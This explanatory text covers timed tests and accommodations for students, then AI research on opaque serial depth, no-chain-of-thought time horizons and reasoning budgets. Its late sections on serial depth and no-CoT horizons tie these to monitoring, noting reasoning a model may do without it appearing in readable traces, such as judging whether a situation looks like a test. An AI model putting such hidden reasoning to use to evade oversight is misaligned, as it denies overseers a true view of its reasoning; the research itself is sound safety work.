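A time limit can also affect comparisons between groups. In some experiments, men outscored women on numerical reasoning under a strict time limit, but the gap disappeared when the researchers relaxed the limit. On the SAT and the GRE, an admission test for graduate school, extra time has not helped women more than men.

Stoevenbelt, Wicherts and colleagues (2022), in *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?*, tried to separate mathematical ability from pace within a single timed test. They used data from 618 women and 176 men at universities in the Netherlands and Austria. The students had 20 minutes for 30 multiple-choice questions, which was too little time for most of them to finish. Of the 25 questions the researchers analysed, students attempted 10.5 on average and got 6.9 right.

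The statistical model gives each student two traits, a completion factor $\theta_0$ and a mathematical ability $\theta_1$. For question $k$,

$$\Pr(\text{reached}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_0-\beta_{0k})}}, \qquad \Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_1-\beta_{1k})}}$$

The first equation gives the chance that a student who has reached the previous question also reaches this one before time runs out. Its $\beta_{0k}$ rises steadily through the test. The second equation applies only to questions the student reached, and $\beta_{1k}$ is the difficulty of the mathematics. The two traits correlated at 0.36, so more able students tended to get further.

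Women scored 0.24 lower than men on the completion factor, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to −0.004, and 0.18 lower on ability, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.04. Stoevenbelt and colleagues conclude that there was a gap in completion but not in ability. That conclusion is too strong, because the first interval only narrowly excludes zero and the second only narrowly includes it. The two intervals overlap almost entirely, so the data can't show that one gap is larger than the other.

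The raw averages suggest that pace accounts for a substantial part of the difference. Men attempted 11.3 questions and got 7.9 right, while women attempted 10.3 and got 6.6 right. If women had attempted one more question at their usual accuracy of about 64%, they would have closed roughly half of the 1.3-point gap. The rest comes from lower accuracy on the questions they attempted, and hurrying could have contributed to that. Nobody in this study had more time, so we can't tell how far the gap would have narrowed without the limit. The researchers also couldn't get the model to work on a second sample of 2,064 Dutch school students.

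### When does an aid replace the skill?

Unlike extra time, a calculator does some of the student's work. Suppose each question in a test has two steps, choosing the right calculation and carrying it out. Ana chooses correctly 90% of the time but gets only 60% of the arithmetic right. Ben chooses correctly 60% of the time and gets 95% of the arithmetic right. If these errors are independent, Ana solves 54% of the questions and Ben solves 57%. A calculator that removes all arithmetic errors raises Ana's score to 90% and Ben's to 60%, which reverses their ranking.

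A calculator removes an obstacle if the exam is meant to test whether people can choose the right calculation, but it replaces the skill being tested if the exam is meant to test arithmetic. Cuff and colleagues give the second case as an example of an inappropriate adjustment.

The interaction hypothesis can't distinguish aids that remove an obstacle from aids that do part of the task. A calculator would help the weakest students most in an arithmetic test, so it could easily pass as an accommodation for them even though it would make the test useless. Sireci and colleagues describe an experiment by Fuchs and colleagues in which students took a mathematics test with several aids, including calculators, extra time and reading aloud. Students with learning disabilities benefited more than others on questions that required them to construct an answer. That result alone doesn't establish which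 kind of aid they received.

A large gain can be a sign that the aid inflated the score. Koretz and Hamilton found that, on Kentucky's state tests, some students with intellectual disabilities who had accommodations scored higher than students without disabilities, a result they considered implausible. Common accommodations in Kentucky included having a scribe and having the questions read aloud or paraphrased. A helper who paraphrases a question may end up explaining it.

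An aid that removes an obstacle in one test can replace the skill being measured in another. *Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests* accepts that extra time may suit a reading test, but warns that reading the text aloud probably changes what the test measures. In a mathematics test, students still have to do the mathematics when the questions are read aloud. Tindal and Fuchs concluded from an earlier review that reading mathematics questions aloud seemed to help students with disabilities but not other students, although some later experiments found either no gain or similar gains for both groups.

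A medical student who can use a reference book in an examination doesn't have to remember the dose of a drug, but still has to work out what is wrong with the patient. The book replaces the skill being tested if the examiner is testing recall, but removes an obstacle if the examiner is testing diagnosis. The student still needs knowledge in an open-book examination, because they have to know what to look up and searching takes time.

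Abedi and colleagues gave 422 eighth-graders a 20-question science test, and randomly gave some of them a dictionary of words from the test. The dictionary raised the scores of students still learning English by about 0.38 standard deviations and did not significantly change the scores of the others. This is good evidence that vocabulary had been an obstacle for the English learners, provided the definitions gave away none of the science. The same dictionary would invalidate a vocabulary test, because it would supply the answers.

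### Trying again after feedback

In an answer-until-correct test, students learn at once whether an answer is right and keep trying until it is. On a question with four options, a student who guesses has a 25% chance of being right on the first try, 50% by the second and 100% by the fourth. Because every student eventually answers correctly, the examiner has to give less credit for later tries.

Suppose a question has four options, and a correct answer on the first, second, third or fourth try earns 3, 2, 1 or 0 points. A student who knows nothing averages 1.5 points out of 3, or 50%, and a student who can rule out two of the wrong options averages 2.5, or 83%. With a single try, they would average 25% and 50%. The retries raise both scores without changing their order, and give the second student credit for partial knowledge when the first try fails.

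Guessing is much less useful when students have to produce their own answers, but feedback can still help a lot. Two students might each get 60% of a set of long calculations right on the first try. When told that an answer is wrong, one finds and corrects the mistake half the time, and the other never does. With a second try, the first student's score rises to 80% and the second's stays at 60%. The second try therefore measures the ability to correct a known mistake, which a single try does not. But the examiner has pointed out which answers are wrong, so 80% is too optimistic if the student will later have to work without anyone checking the answers.

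### Checking the score against later performance

Another way to judge a relaxed test condition is to check how well its scores predict later performance. Braun and colleagues found that accommodated SAT scores predicted college grades about as well as standard scores did for students with visual or physical disabilities, but predicted higher grades than students with learning disabilities went on to earn. Cahalan and colleagues later found the same overprediction for students with learning disabilities who had extra time.

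Weiner and colleagues discuss a study of American medical students in which 449 who had received extra time on their admission test passed their licensing examinations at lower rates than 76,262 who had not. The extra time could have overcompensated for the students' disabilities, but their later performance also depended on the conditions of the licensing examinations. The researchers didn't know which students had extra time in those examinations too. Some may have lost it, in which case their admission scores could have measured their knowledge accurately and still overestimated how they would do under a tighter limit.

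## What can a language model do in a single forward pass?

In a single forward pass, a model's layers run once, in order, whether the question is easy or hard. The no-CoT condition therefore limits how many steps a model can take in sequence. This differs from a time limit, under which people can hurry through easy questions to leave more time for hard ones.

### Why the steps run out

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A single layer does a very large number of calculations in parallel. But a calculation that needs another's result generally has to happen in a later layer, and the number of layers is limited.

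Some work can be done in parallel, so ten people can check ten invoices as fast as one person can check one. They can't speed up the earlier puzzle (start with 7, then triple and subtract 5 four times) by dividing up the rounds, because each round needs the result of the last. But one of them might notice that the four rounds are equivalent to multiplying the first number by 81 and subtracting 200, which also gives 367 and takes two steps instead of eight. A model that answers "367" at once may have used this shortcut, so the right answer doesn't establish that it went through all four rounds.

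In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) draw on widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are. If these conjectures are true, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time still need many steps in sequence, however many calculations run side by side. One such problem is planning a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. The theory describes what happens as problems grow, so it can't be used to predict the problem size at which a particular model will fail.

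When a model reasons in writing, each forward pass can build on results it has already written down, so the chain of steps can be as long as the token budget allows. But any part of the chain that is too long for a single pass has to go through at least one token that a person could read.

### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure this with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through something a person can read. They break the network down into operations that each take at most two numbers, and count the operations along the longest path. They don't count layers because designers disagree about what makes up one layer.

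Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps. The first step adds four pairs, the second adds the four sums in two pairs, and the third adds the last two sums. Adding a thousand numbers takes ten steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a small network as an illustration. It has one input, two layers of four units and one output, and its longest path has nine steps.

The formal definition is

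$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function that the network computes, $C$ is any circuit of simple operations that computes the same function, and $P$ is a path through that circuit from input to output. The definition takes the shallowest circuit because a network may use more steps than its function needs. It also caps the size of the circuit, because otherwise a lookup table with the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow.

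Nobody can search every possible circuit, so researchers work out the depth of one and treat it as an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, and the bound reaches 11,662 at the model's maximum length.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives a rough formula for any standard transformer:

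$$\text{depth} \approx L \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17\right)$$

$L$ is the number of layers and $D$ is the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network). The brackets round up. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Doubling the text raises this to 8,700 and doubling the width raises it to 9,000, but doubling the layers raises it to 17,200. A developer could therefore make such a model far larger by widening it, without giving it many more steps in sequence. Redwood Research found that depth has grown slowly in open models and that none of those that reason in ordinary writing has a depth above 17,000.

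Outsiders can't check the depth of closed models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who responded to concerns about Astra's design by saying that the depth of the company's frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That rules out a drastic redesign but would still allow a doubling of depth, which Redwood Research considers equivalent to years of ordinary growth.

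The figure also depends on what counts as readable. In an experimental design called COCONUT, the model's final internal numbers become its next input without being turned into a token. The depth of one pass is then multiplied by the number of such steps, so a hundred steps would give the invented model a depth of 860,000. Other designs are harder to classify. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that produces text by revising it over many rounds. The upper bound on its depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma model if nobody can interpret what passes between the rounds, and 1.1 times if people can.

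Sheffield and colleagues try to settle such cases with a rule about how the model learned to produce its output. Roughly, text counts as readable if the model first learned to write it by imitating material that people understand, and if nobody has since added new symbols or trained the model to use the old ones as a code for its internal numbers. The rule lets a developer calculate the depth before training starts. But ordinary later training never changes the calculated depth, even if it makes the reasoning traces illegible. The researchers accept this drawback and present depth as a complement to direct tests.

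Direct tests are also necessary because a model's depth only sets an upper limit on what it can do in one pass. An untrained network with 100 layers has the same depth as a trained one, but it hasn't learned to do any tasks.

### The time-horizon method

METR, a research non-profit, measures what models can do by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

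METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt each task against a clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. The model then attempts every task several times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

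$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the human time. A higher $\alpha$ means a more able model, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls each time the human time doubles. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

Suppose the best fit for some model is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, with time in minutes. The curve then predicts these success rates:

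| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 88% |
| 2 minutes | 73% |
| 4 minutes | 50% |
| 8 minutes | 27% |
| 16 minutes | 12% |

The 50% time horizon is four minutes. The 80% horizon, which comes from the same curve, is only about a minute and a half.

The four minutes in a four-minute horizon are human time, which measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works. On any particular four-minute task, the model's chance of success may be well above or below 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's software tasks. Among tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

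The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve and found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time for most task lengths. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, however, it hardly rises. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

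### About three minutes without written reasoning

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors applied the method to models that must answer without writing out any reasoning, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use, and skills relevant to safety, such as reasoning about deception.

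To prevent written reasoning, they prompted the model on each benchmark to give only its answer and constrained its output to a fixed format. A ban on written reasoning is easiest to enforce when the answer is a number or a letter. A model that writes a program can reason in the comments, so the instructions for one set of command-line tasks banned comments. The main results exclude long answers and tasks with many turns. Even a short answer can take several tokens, so the condition is close to a single forward pass but not always identical to it.

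The researchers used existing data on human times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to estimate the rest, giving it real human times as examples. Each time is meant to be how long a person would take with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Unlike the model being tested, the person could write down intermediate results, because the aim was to find out how much human work, done in the ordinary way, one pass can replace.

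Ward and colleagues used a second scale that involves no people. They had an older reasoning model, o3-mini, attempt each question eight times, and they used the length of its shortest successful reasoning trace as the question's length. They dropped any question that o3-mini never solved.

GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes of human time, or about 1,500 tokens of o3-mini's reasoning. The token figure is surprising given the limit on serial steps, because o3-mini ran about 1,500 forward passes to write a trace that long, while GPT-5.5 gets about half of such questions right with only a few. Much of the trace was probably not essential. Parts of it may have restated the question or checked a result, or GPT-5.5 may have found a method that needs fewer serial steps.

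Human minutes can be similarly misleading, because "three minutes" is an average over different kinds of work. A person might spend two of those minutes reading a long passage, while a transformer processes all the words of its input in parallel. Another person might spend them on long division, which is much harder to do in parallel. The figure therefore doesn't mean that one forward pass contains three minutes of human thought.

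### Two rates of growth

The no-CoT horizon has roughly doubled every year since 2019. METR's horizon, for models that can reason in writing and use tools, has grown faster:

| Trend | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT, in human time | 373 days | 167 to 691 days |
| No-CoT, in o3-mini tokens | 437 days | 341 to 571 days |
| METR's 2025 trend, as Ward and colleagues give it | 182 days | not given |

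At these rates, the no-CoT horizon grows nearly fourfold in two years, while METR's grows sixteenfold. Ward and colleagues found that the two horizons grew at similar speeds until GPT-4 and then diverged. They conclude that most capability gains since then have come from written reasoning, not more reasoning within a pass.

The interval for the no-CoT doubling time, 167 to 691 days, includes 182 days, so this estimate alone doesn't rule out that both horizons double at the same speed. The lengths of the horizons are better evidence of a gap. GPT-5 managed tasks of more than two hours with tools and written reasoning, while the newer GPT-5.5 managed tasks of about three minutes without them. The two models were tested on different tasks, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of about 46 times.

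It is less clear how much of the gap comes from written reasoning. The models METR tested also had tools, a scaffold and many turns to correct mistakes. METR hadn't published a horizon for GPT-5.5 when Ward and colleagues' figure for it came out, so there was no direct comparison for that model. To isolate the effect of written reasoning, someone would have to give one model the same questions with and without it and change nothing else.

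METR's own estimate has also changed. It originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is somewhat slower than 182 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Very long tasks are expensive to time, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Given the 131-day estimate, 182 days is probably too slow for recent models with tools, which would make the difference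 from the no-CoT trend larger.

Ward and colleagues extend their trend to about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. These projections are very uncertain. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 21-fold with a doubling time of 167 days, but only about twofold with a doubling time of 691 days. There is also little data at the upper end, because a single benchmark supplies nearly all the questions in the main analysis that take people more than half an hour. If difficulty rises as little between 2 and 30 minutes on these benchmarks as it does on METR's tasks, models could cross that range quickly, but an eightfold increase would then be less of an achievement than it sounds.

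### Reasoning or recall?

When a model immediately answers a question that would take a person three minutes, it may have worked out the answer or seen it before. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks test factual recall. They think the result is still a good but imperfect measure of reasoning, because many of the other questions require a lot of reasoning.

Questions that combine several facts help to distinguish working out an answer from recalling a memorised one. An example is "Which river runs through the capital of the country where Chopin was born?" To work out the answer, the model has to get from Chopin to Poland, from Poland to Warsaw, and from Warsaw to the Vistula. It probably learned each fact separately, and is less likely to have memorised the answer to the whole question. Without chain of thought, it must find the first fact early enough in the forward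 pass for later layers to use it to look up the next.

Ryan Greenblatt, whose work Ward and colleagues extended, tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* and found that recent models can combine two or three real facts without writing anything down. Greenblatt tried to remove questions that a model could answer correctly without combining facts. In the Chopin example, a model might answer "Vistula" only because the word often appears with "Chopin". The questions were not very diverse, so it is hard to know how far the result extends.

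Researchers make up synthetic facts so that no combination of them can appear in ordinary text. Models are much worse at combining these than real facts. Some of their success with real facts may therefore come from associations like the one between Chopin and the Vistula. But models have also seen real facts thousands of times in different contexts, and may have learned them in a form that is easier to use. We can't tell from the difference in performance which explanation is right.

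For arithmetic, a tester can rule out memorised answers more simply by changing the starting numbers, as in the puzzle.

### How the format changes the score

Greenblatt also tested models on mathematics problems without written reasoning, and found that small changes to the prompt made a large difference. Recent models scored higher when the problem was followed by filler tokens, which are extra tokens with no content, or when it was repeated several times. In the later tests with combined facts, filler tokens again greatly improved the performance of the most capable models, and repetition worked about as well.

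Filler tokens add almost nothing to serial depth, because the model processes them in parallel through the same number of layers. The gain most likely comes from the extra positions, which give the model more room for parallel calculations. The scores without filler were therefore below what the same layers could do, so the number of layers wasn't the only limit on the models' performance.

The no-CoT condition thus also has an elicitation gap. Developers train current models to reason before they answer, so requiring an immediate answer is unfamiliar and may lower their scores. Ward and colleagues therefore treat their horizon as a lower bound, which is right if the horizon describes which questions a model can answer immediately. It doesn't show that the model does at least three minutes' worth of reasoning, because memorised answers raise the score without any reasoning, and nobody knows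 whether they raise it more than the unfamiliar format lowers it.

### How much do the human times matter?

Errors in the human time estimates affect the horizon more than its growth rate. If every estimate were twice the true time, every model's horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

A reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. Varying the human times in several ways never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If Ward and colleagues' human times were off by a factor of 2.3, GPT-5.5's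 horizon could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7 minutes.

The doubling time is reliable only if errors in the human times are similar for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. The no-CoT study has a related weakness, because Claude estimated many of its human times. If Claude tends to overestimate times for hard questions more than for easy ones, the trend will look too steep. Using only the questions that people were timed on gives a doubling time of 349 days, close to the original 373, but the interval runs from 166 to 1,883 days, so the measured times only weakly support the original figure.

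The horizon matters to anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning traces, because whatever the model can work out in a single pass may not appear in them. Ward and colleagues don't claim that current models conceal reasoning in practice. They suggest that three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for a complex long-term plan. The benchmarks didn't measure this directly. There are also theoretical reasons to expect models to have trouble planning in one pass, but a model can spread a plan over many passes by writing parts of it down.

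## What does written reasoning add, and is it like extra time?

The gap between the no-CoT horizon and METR's horizon reflects differences in tools and tasks as well as the effect of written reasoning. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, isolated the effect of written reasoning by giving a model the same questions each time and changing only how much of its reasoning it could use.

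### Cutting a trace short

The researchers tested five open models (three Qwen3 models from Alibaba and two gpt-oss models from OpenAI) on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, with four options each, and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader test with ten options. Each model wrote a full reasoning trace for every question. The researchers then kept only the first part of each trace, closed the reasoning there and recorded which option the model scored highest. If a trace had already ended by that point, they kept the model's own answer. The models had no warning of the limit.

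These are the MMLU-Pro results:

| Model | No reasoning | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39.0% | 49.4% | 64.3% | 68.3% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0% | 52.6% | 65.1% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.4% | 64.1% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.4% | 71.2% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

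Random guessing would score 10%, so Qwen3-14B can already answer many of these questions in a single pass. Its first 512 tokens of reasoning add 9.6 points, the next 1,536 add 10.8, and the following 6,144 add only 5.8. By 8,192 tokens, about 94% of its traces have ended on their own. On the science questions, which need more reasoning, the model rises from 37.4% to only 42.4% with 512 tokens but reaches 62.6% with its full trace.

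Some of this gain could come from having more tokens to process, since filler tokens also raised some models' scores in Greenblatt's tests. Carlon and colleagues checked this by replacing each partial trace with other text of the same length. Averaged over the limits and both tests, Qwen3-14B got 52% right after its own partial traces, 43% after the same tokens in shuffled order, 39% after random tokens and 34% after a trace about a different question. The content of the reasoning therefore matters, and coherent reasoning about a different question seems to hurt accuracy more than shuffled or random tokens do.

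### Finished quickly or interrupted

The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, which OpenAI trained into them. Carlon and colleagues let each model finish a question at low or medium effort and counted the tokens it used. They then cut the model's high-effort trace for the same question at that length. The finished runs were more accurate than the cut high-effort runs in all eight comparisons (two models, two tests and two lower settings), by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. But high effort could be more accurate when the model was allowed to finish.

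Low effort gives higher accuracy when the token limit is tight, but high effort can overtake it as the limit rises. An evaluator who combines the highest effort setting with a tight limit may therefore get a lower score than one who chooses low effort. This resembles the crossing speed-ability curves of Mia and Noah, who swapped places when the time limit changed.

The two curves come from the same model at two effort settings, and they differ mostly in when the model finishes. With a limit of 512 tokens, gpt-oss-120b scored 19.0 points higher on the science questions at low effort than at high effort, and 15.8 of those points came from questions it had finished only at low effort. Where both runs were still unfinished, neither setting was clearly better in any of the eight comparisons. Comparing the runs at the length where the low-effort run stops also favours low effort, because that run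 has just reached an answer while the other may be halfway through a calculation.

The curves of different models can also cross. In the table, Qwen3-14B leads gpt-oss-20b by 7 points without reasoning, trails it by about 4 with 512 tokens and leads by about 4 with full traces. Differences of this size are uncertain with 500 questions, and the two models divide text into tokens differently. Even so, it would be hard to say which model is better at MMLU-Pro without giving a token limit.

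A finished run can also be confidently wrong. In 21% to 36% of the finished lower-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000. This happened in at most 12% of the interrupted high-effort runs. By contrast, the students in Gonthier's study were less confident under time pressure and seemed to know they were doing worse.

### Announcing the limit

Qwen3-14B barely adjusted when Carlon and colleagues told it how many tokens it could use, whereas people who see a countdown hurry, sometimes more than they need to. Stating a limit shortened the model's typical trace by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit made little difference. On the science questions, the median trace was about 3,740 tokens when the stated limit was 512 and 3,925 when it was 16,384. Only 1.9% of traces stayed within the 512-token limit. At a given cut-off, stating the limit changed accuracy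 by between −0.9 and +2.0 points.

The model did encode the announced limit at first. Just before the model began to reason about a science question, a simple classifier could read the limit from the model's activations with 94% accuracy. Once reasoning was under way, the classifier mostly did no better than chance.

A plain instruction to reason concisely and reach a usable answer quickly worked better. On MMLU-Pro, it cut the median trace from 1,083 tokens to 679 and raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from traces finishing sooner, but accuracy on unfinished traces also rose by 2.7 points. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was only 1.0 point and could have been due to chance.

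These experiments use mainly two multiple-choice tests and cover two families of fairly small open models, so larger models may manage a stated limit better. The limits are also far smaller than the millions of tokens that some agent runs use.

### When more reasoning adds little

Written reasoning can't supply information that the model failed to take in. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual tasks on which GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with no reasoning and 10.6% at its highest reasoning effort, which cost nearly a hundred times as much. Claude Fable 5 did no better at 31 times the cost. People did far better on the same tasks, and the models' main problem was extracting the right details from the image.

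Longer chains also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes a hundred steps without error only 37% of the time. The benchmark *LongCoT* has 2,500 problems whose steps are each manageable but whose solutions take tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens. At its release, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores illustrate the difficulty rather than the current limit.

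A model may also reach the right answer and then abandon it. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tracked the answers of six models as they reasoned and found that average accuracy ended 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak, although most of the later steps did not change the answer. The true losses are probably somewhat smaller, because picking the highest point of a noisy curve afterwards overestimates the peak.

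More reasoning can also fail to correct a wrong start. Carlon and colleagues took partial traces from runs that had ended in a wrong answer. Immediate answers from these traces were right 20% to 30% of the time. Long continuations raised this to between 27% and 38%, but 36% to 56% of them ended with the original wrong answer.

### When more reasoning does harm

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, the model has to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange, but the prompt also contains several irrelevant probability statements. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning traces grew longer. In those traces, the model considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

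The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one, they requested different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they let the model choose, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest when it chose the length, but requesting more reasoning caused no such drop. The drop may therefore reflect confusion that made some runs both long and wrong. Similarly, longer runs on logic puzzles were often less accurate when models chose the length, while requesting more reasoning helped several models. Like Gonthier's random assignment, requesting different amounts of reasoning gives better evidence of what extra reasoning does than letting the model choose.

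Written reasoning can make some answers worse even when the tester sets how much of it the model does. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested whether models recognise that a question has no determinate answer. They did so 77.1% of the time when answering directly and 62.1% when instructed to reason the most. On ordinary questions, accuracy stayed close to 82%. A model that has to produce an argument may produce one even when the question doesn't support it.

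The effect can also differ between models on the same questions. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, high effort raised the Sol model's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Even Sol's accuracy did not improve on every task, rising from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but falling from 70% to 50% on another apparatus. Evaluators who want a model's best score have to try several effort settings, because the highest may not produce it.

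### Can trace length help measure ability?

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, estimate a model's ability from its accuracy and the length of its traces together. They adapt van der Linden's approach to human response times, with tokens in place of seconds:

$$\Pr(R_{ij}=1) = \Phi(a_j\theta_i + b_j)$$

$$\ln T_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\omega_j - \varphi_j\tau_i,\ \lambda_j)$$

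$$(\theta_i, \tau_i) \sim \mathrm{Normal}\left(0,\ \begin{pmatrix}1 & \rho\\ \rho & 1\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

The first equation covers accuracy. $R_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is how easy the question is, and $a_j$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability.

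The second equation describes the trace length $T_{ij}$. Here $\omega_j$ is how much reasoning the question requires, and $\tau_i$ is the model's "speed", which is high if it writes little. $\varphi_j$ sets how strongly length depends on speed, and $\lambda_j$ sets how much length varies at random.

The third equation links the two traits through their correlation, $\rho$. If the traits were uncorrelated, trace length would give no information about ability. Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open models on 600 competition mathematics questions, with up to 10,240 tokens of reasoning per question. The correlation was strongly negative on all four sets of questions, and strongest on the hardest set. More able models wrote longer traces, much as the higher-scoring students in Gonthier's untimed group took longer.

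The benefit is a more precise estimate of ability. For large tests, the precision (one divided by the variance of the estimate) is

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2} + \sum_j \frac{a_j^2\,\phi(a_j\theta + b_j)^2}{\Phi(a_j\theta + b_j)\left[1-\Phi(a_j\theta + b_j)\right]}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve. The sum is the information from right and wrong answers, and it grows with every question. The first term is 1 if speed and ability are unrelated and about 2.8 if $\rho$ is −0.8. Suppose a short test supplies 5 units of information. Trace lengths then raise the precision from 6 to 7.8, which reduces the typical error by 12%. If a long test supplies 50 units, the reduction is under 2%.

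The joint model predicted language models' answers to unseen questions with an average error of 0.183, compared with 0.269 for a model based on accuracy alone. It also changed some rankings. On AIME25, a set of 30 hard problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking got 15 right with an average trace of 5,168 tokens, and its Instruct counterpart got 14 right with 5,922. Accuracy alone puts Thinking ahead, but the joint model puts Instruct ahead. Longer traces don't always raise a model's rank, though. Qwen3-32B also got 14 right, with 8,333 tokens, and ranked below both.

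This may be a sensible way to predict future scores, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model has reached a fixed standard, because making a model wordier without changing any of its answers would raise its estimated ability. The method also assumes that length and ability are related in the same way for every model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may break this assumption by writing long, mistaken traces on hard questions.

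The link reversed in *TuringSpace* (2026), which tested ten models on interactive versions of the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Models that wrote more reasoning per attempt succeeded less often (correlation −0.75). The stronger models concentrated their reasoning on hard puzzles, while the weaker models wrote almost as much on easy ones. Both correlations compare different models, so they don't show what would happen if a particular model reasoned for longer.

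### Six problems and one budget

Most benchmarks give a model a separate budget for each question, so it never has to decide how to divide a budget between questions. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the model one shared budget for a set of six problems. Each set has three easy problems, two medium and one hard, drawn from mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The budget is 20% or 80% of what that model would use without a limit. One version limits tokens, and another limits the number of tool actions the model can take as an agent.

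The researchers also ran every problem alone, five times at each of several budget levels, and used the results to calculate the best split of the shared budget, which they call the oracle. With 20% of its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 2.34 of six mathematics problems, while the oracle would have solved 3.94. Across 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and version, the oracle did better than the model in 71 and tied in one. Without tools, models averaged 1.16 fewer correct answers out of six than the oracle.

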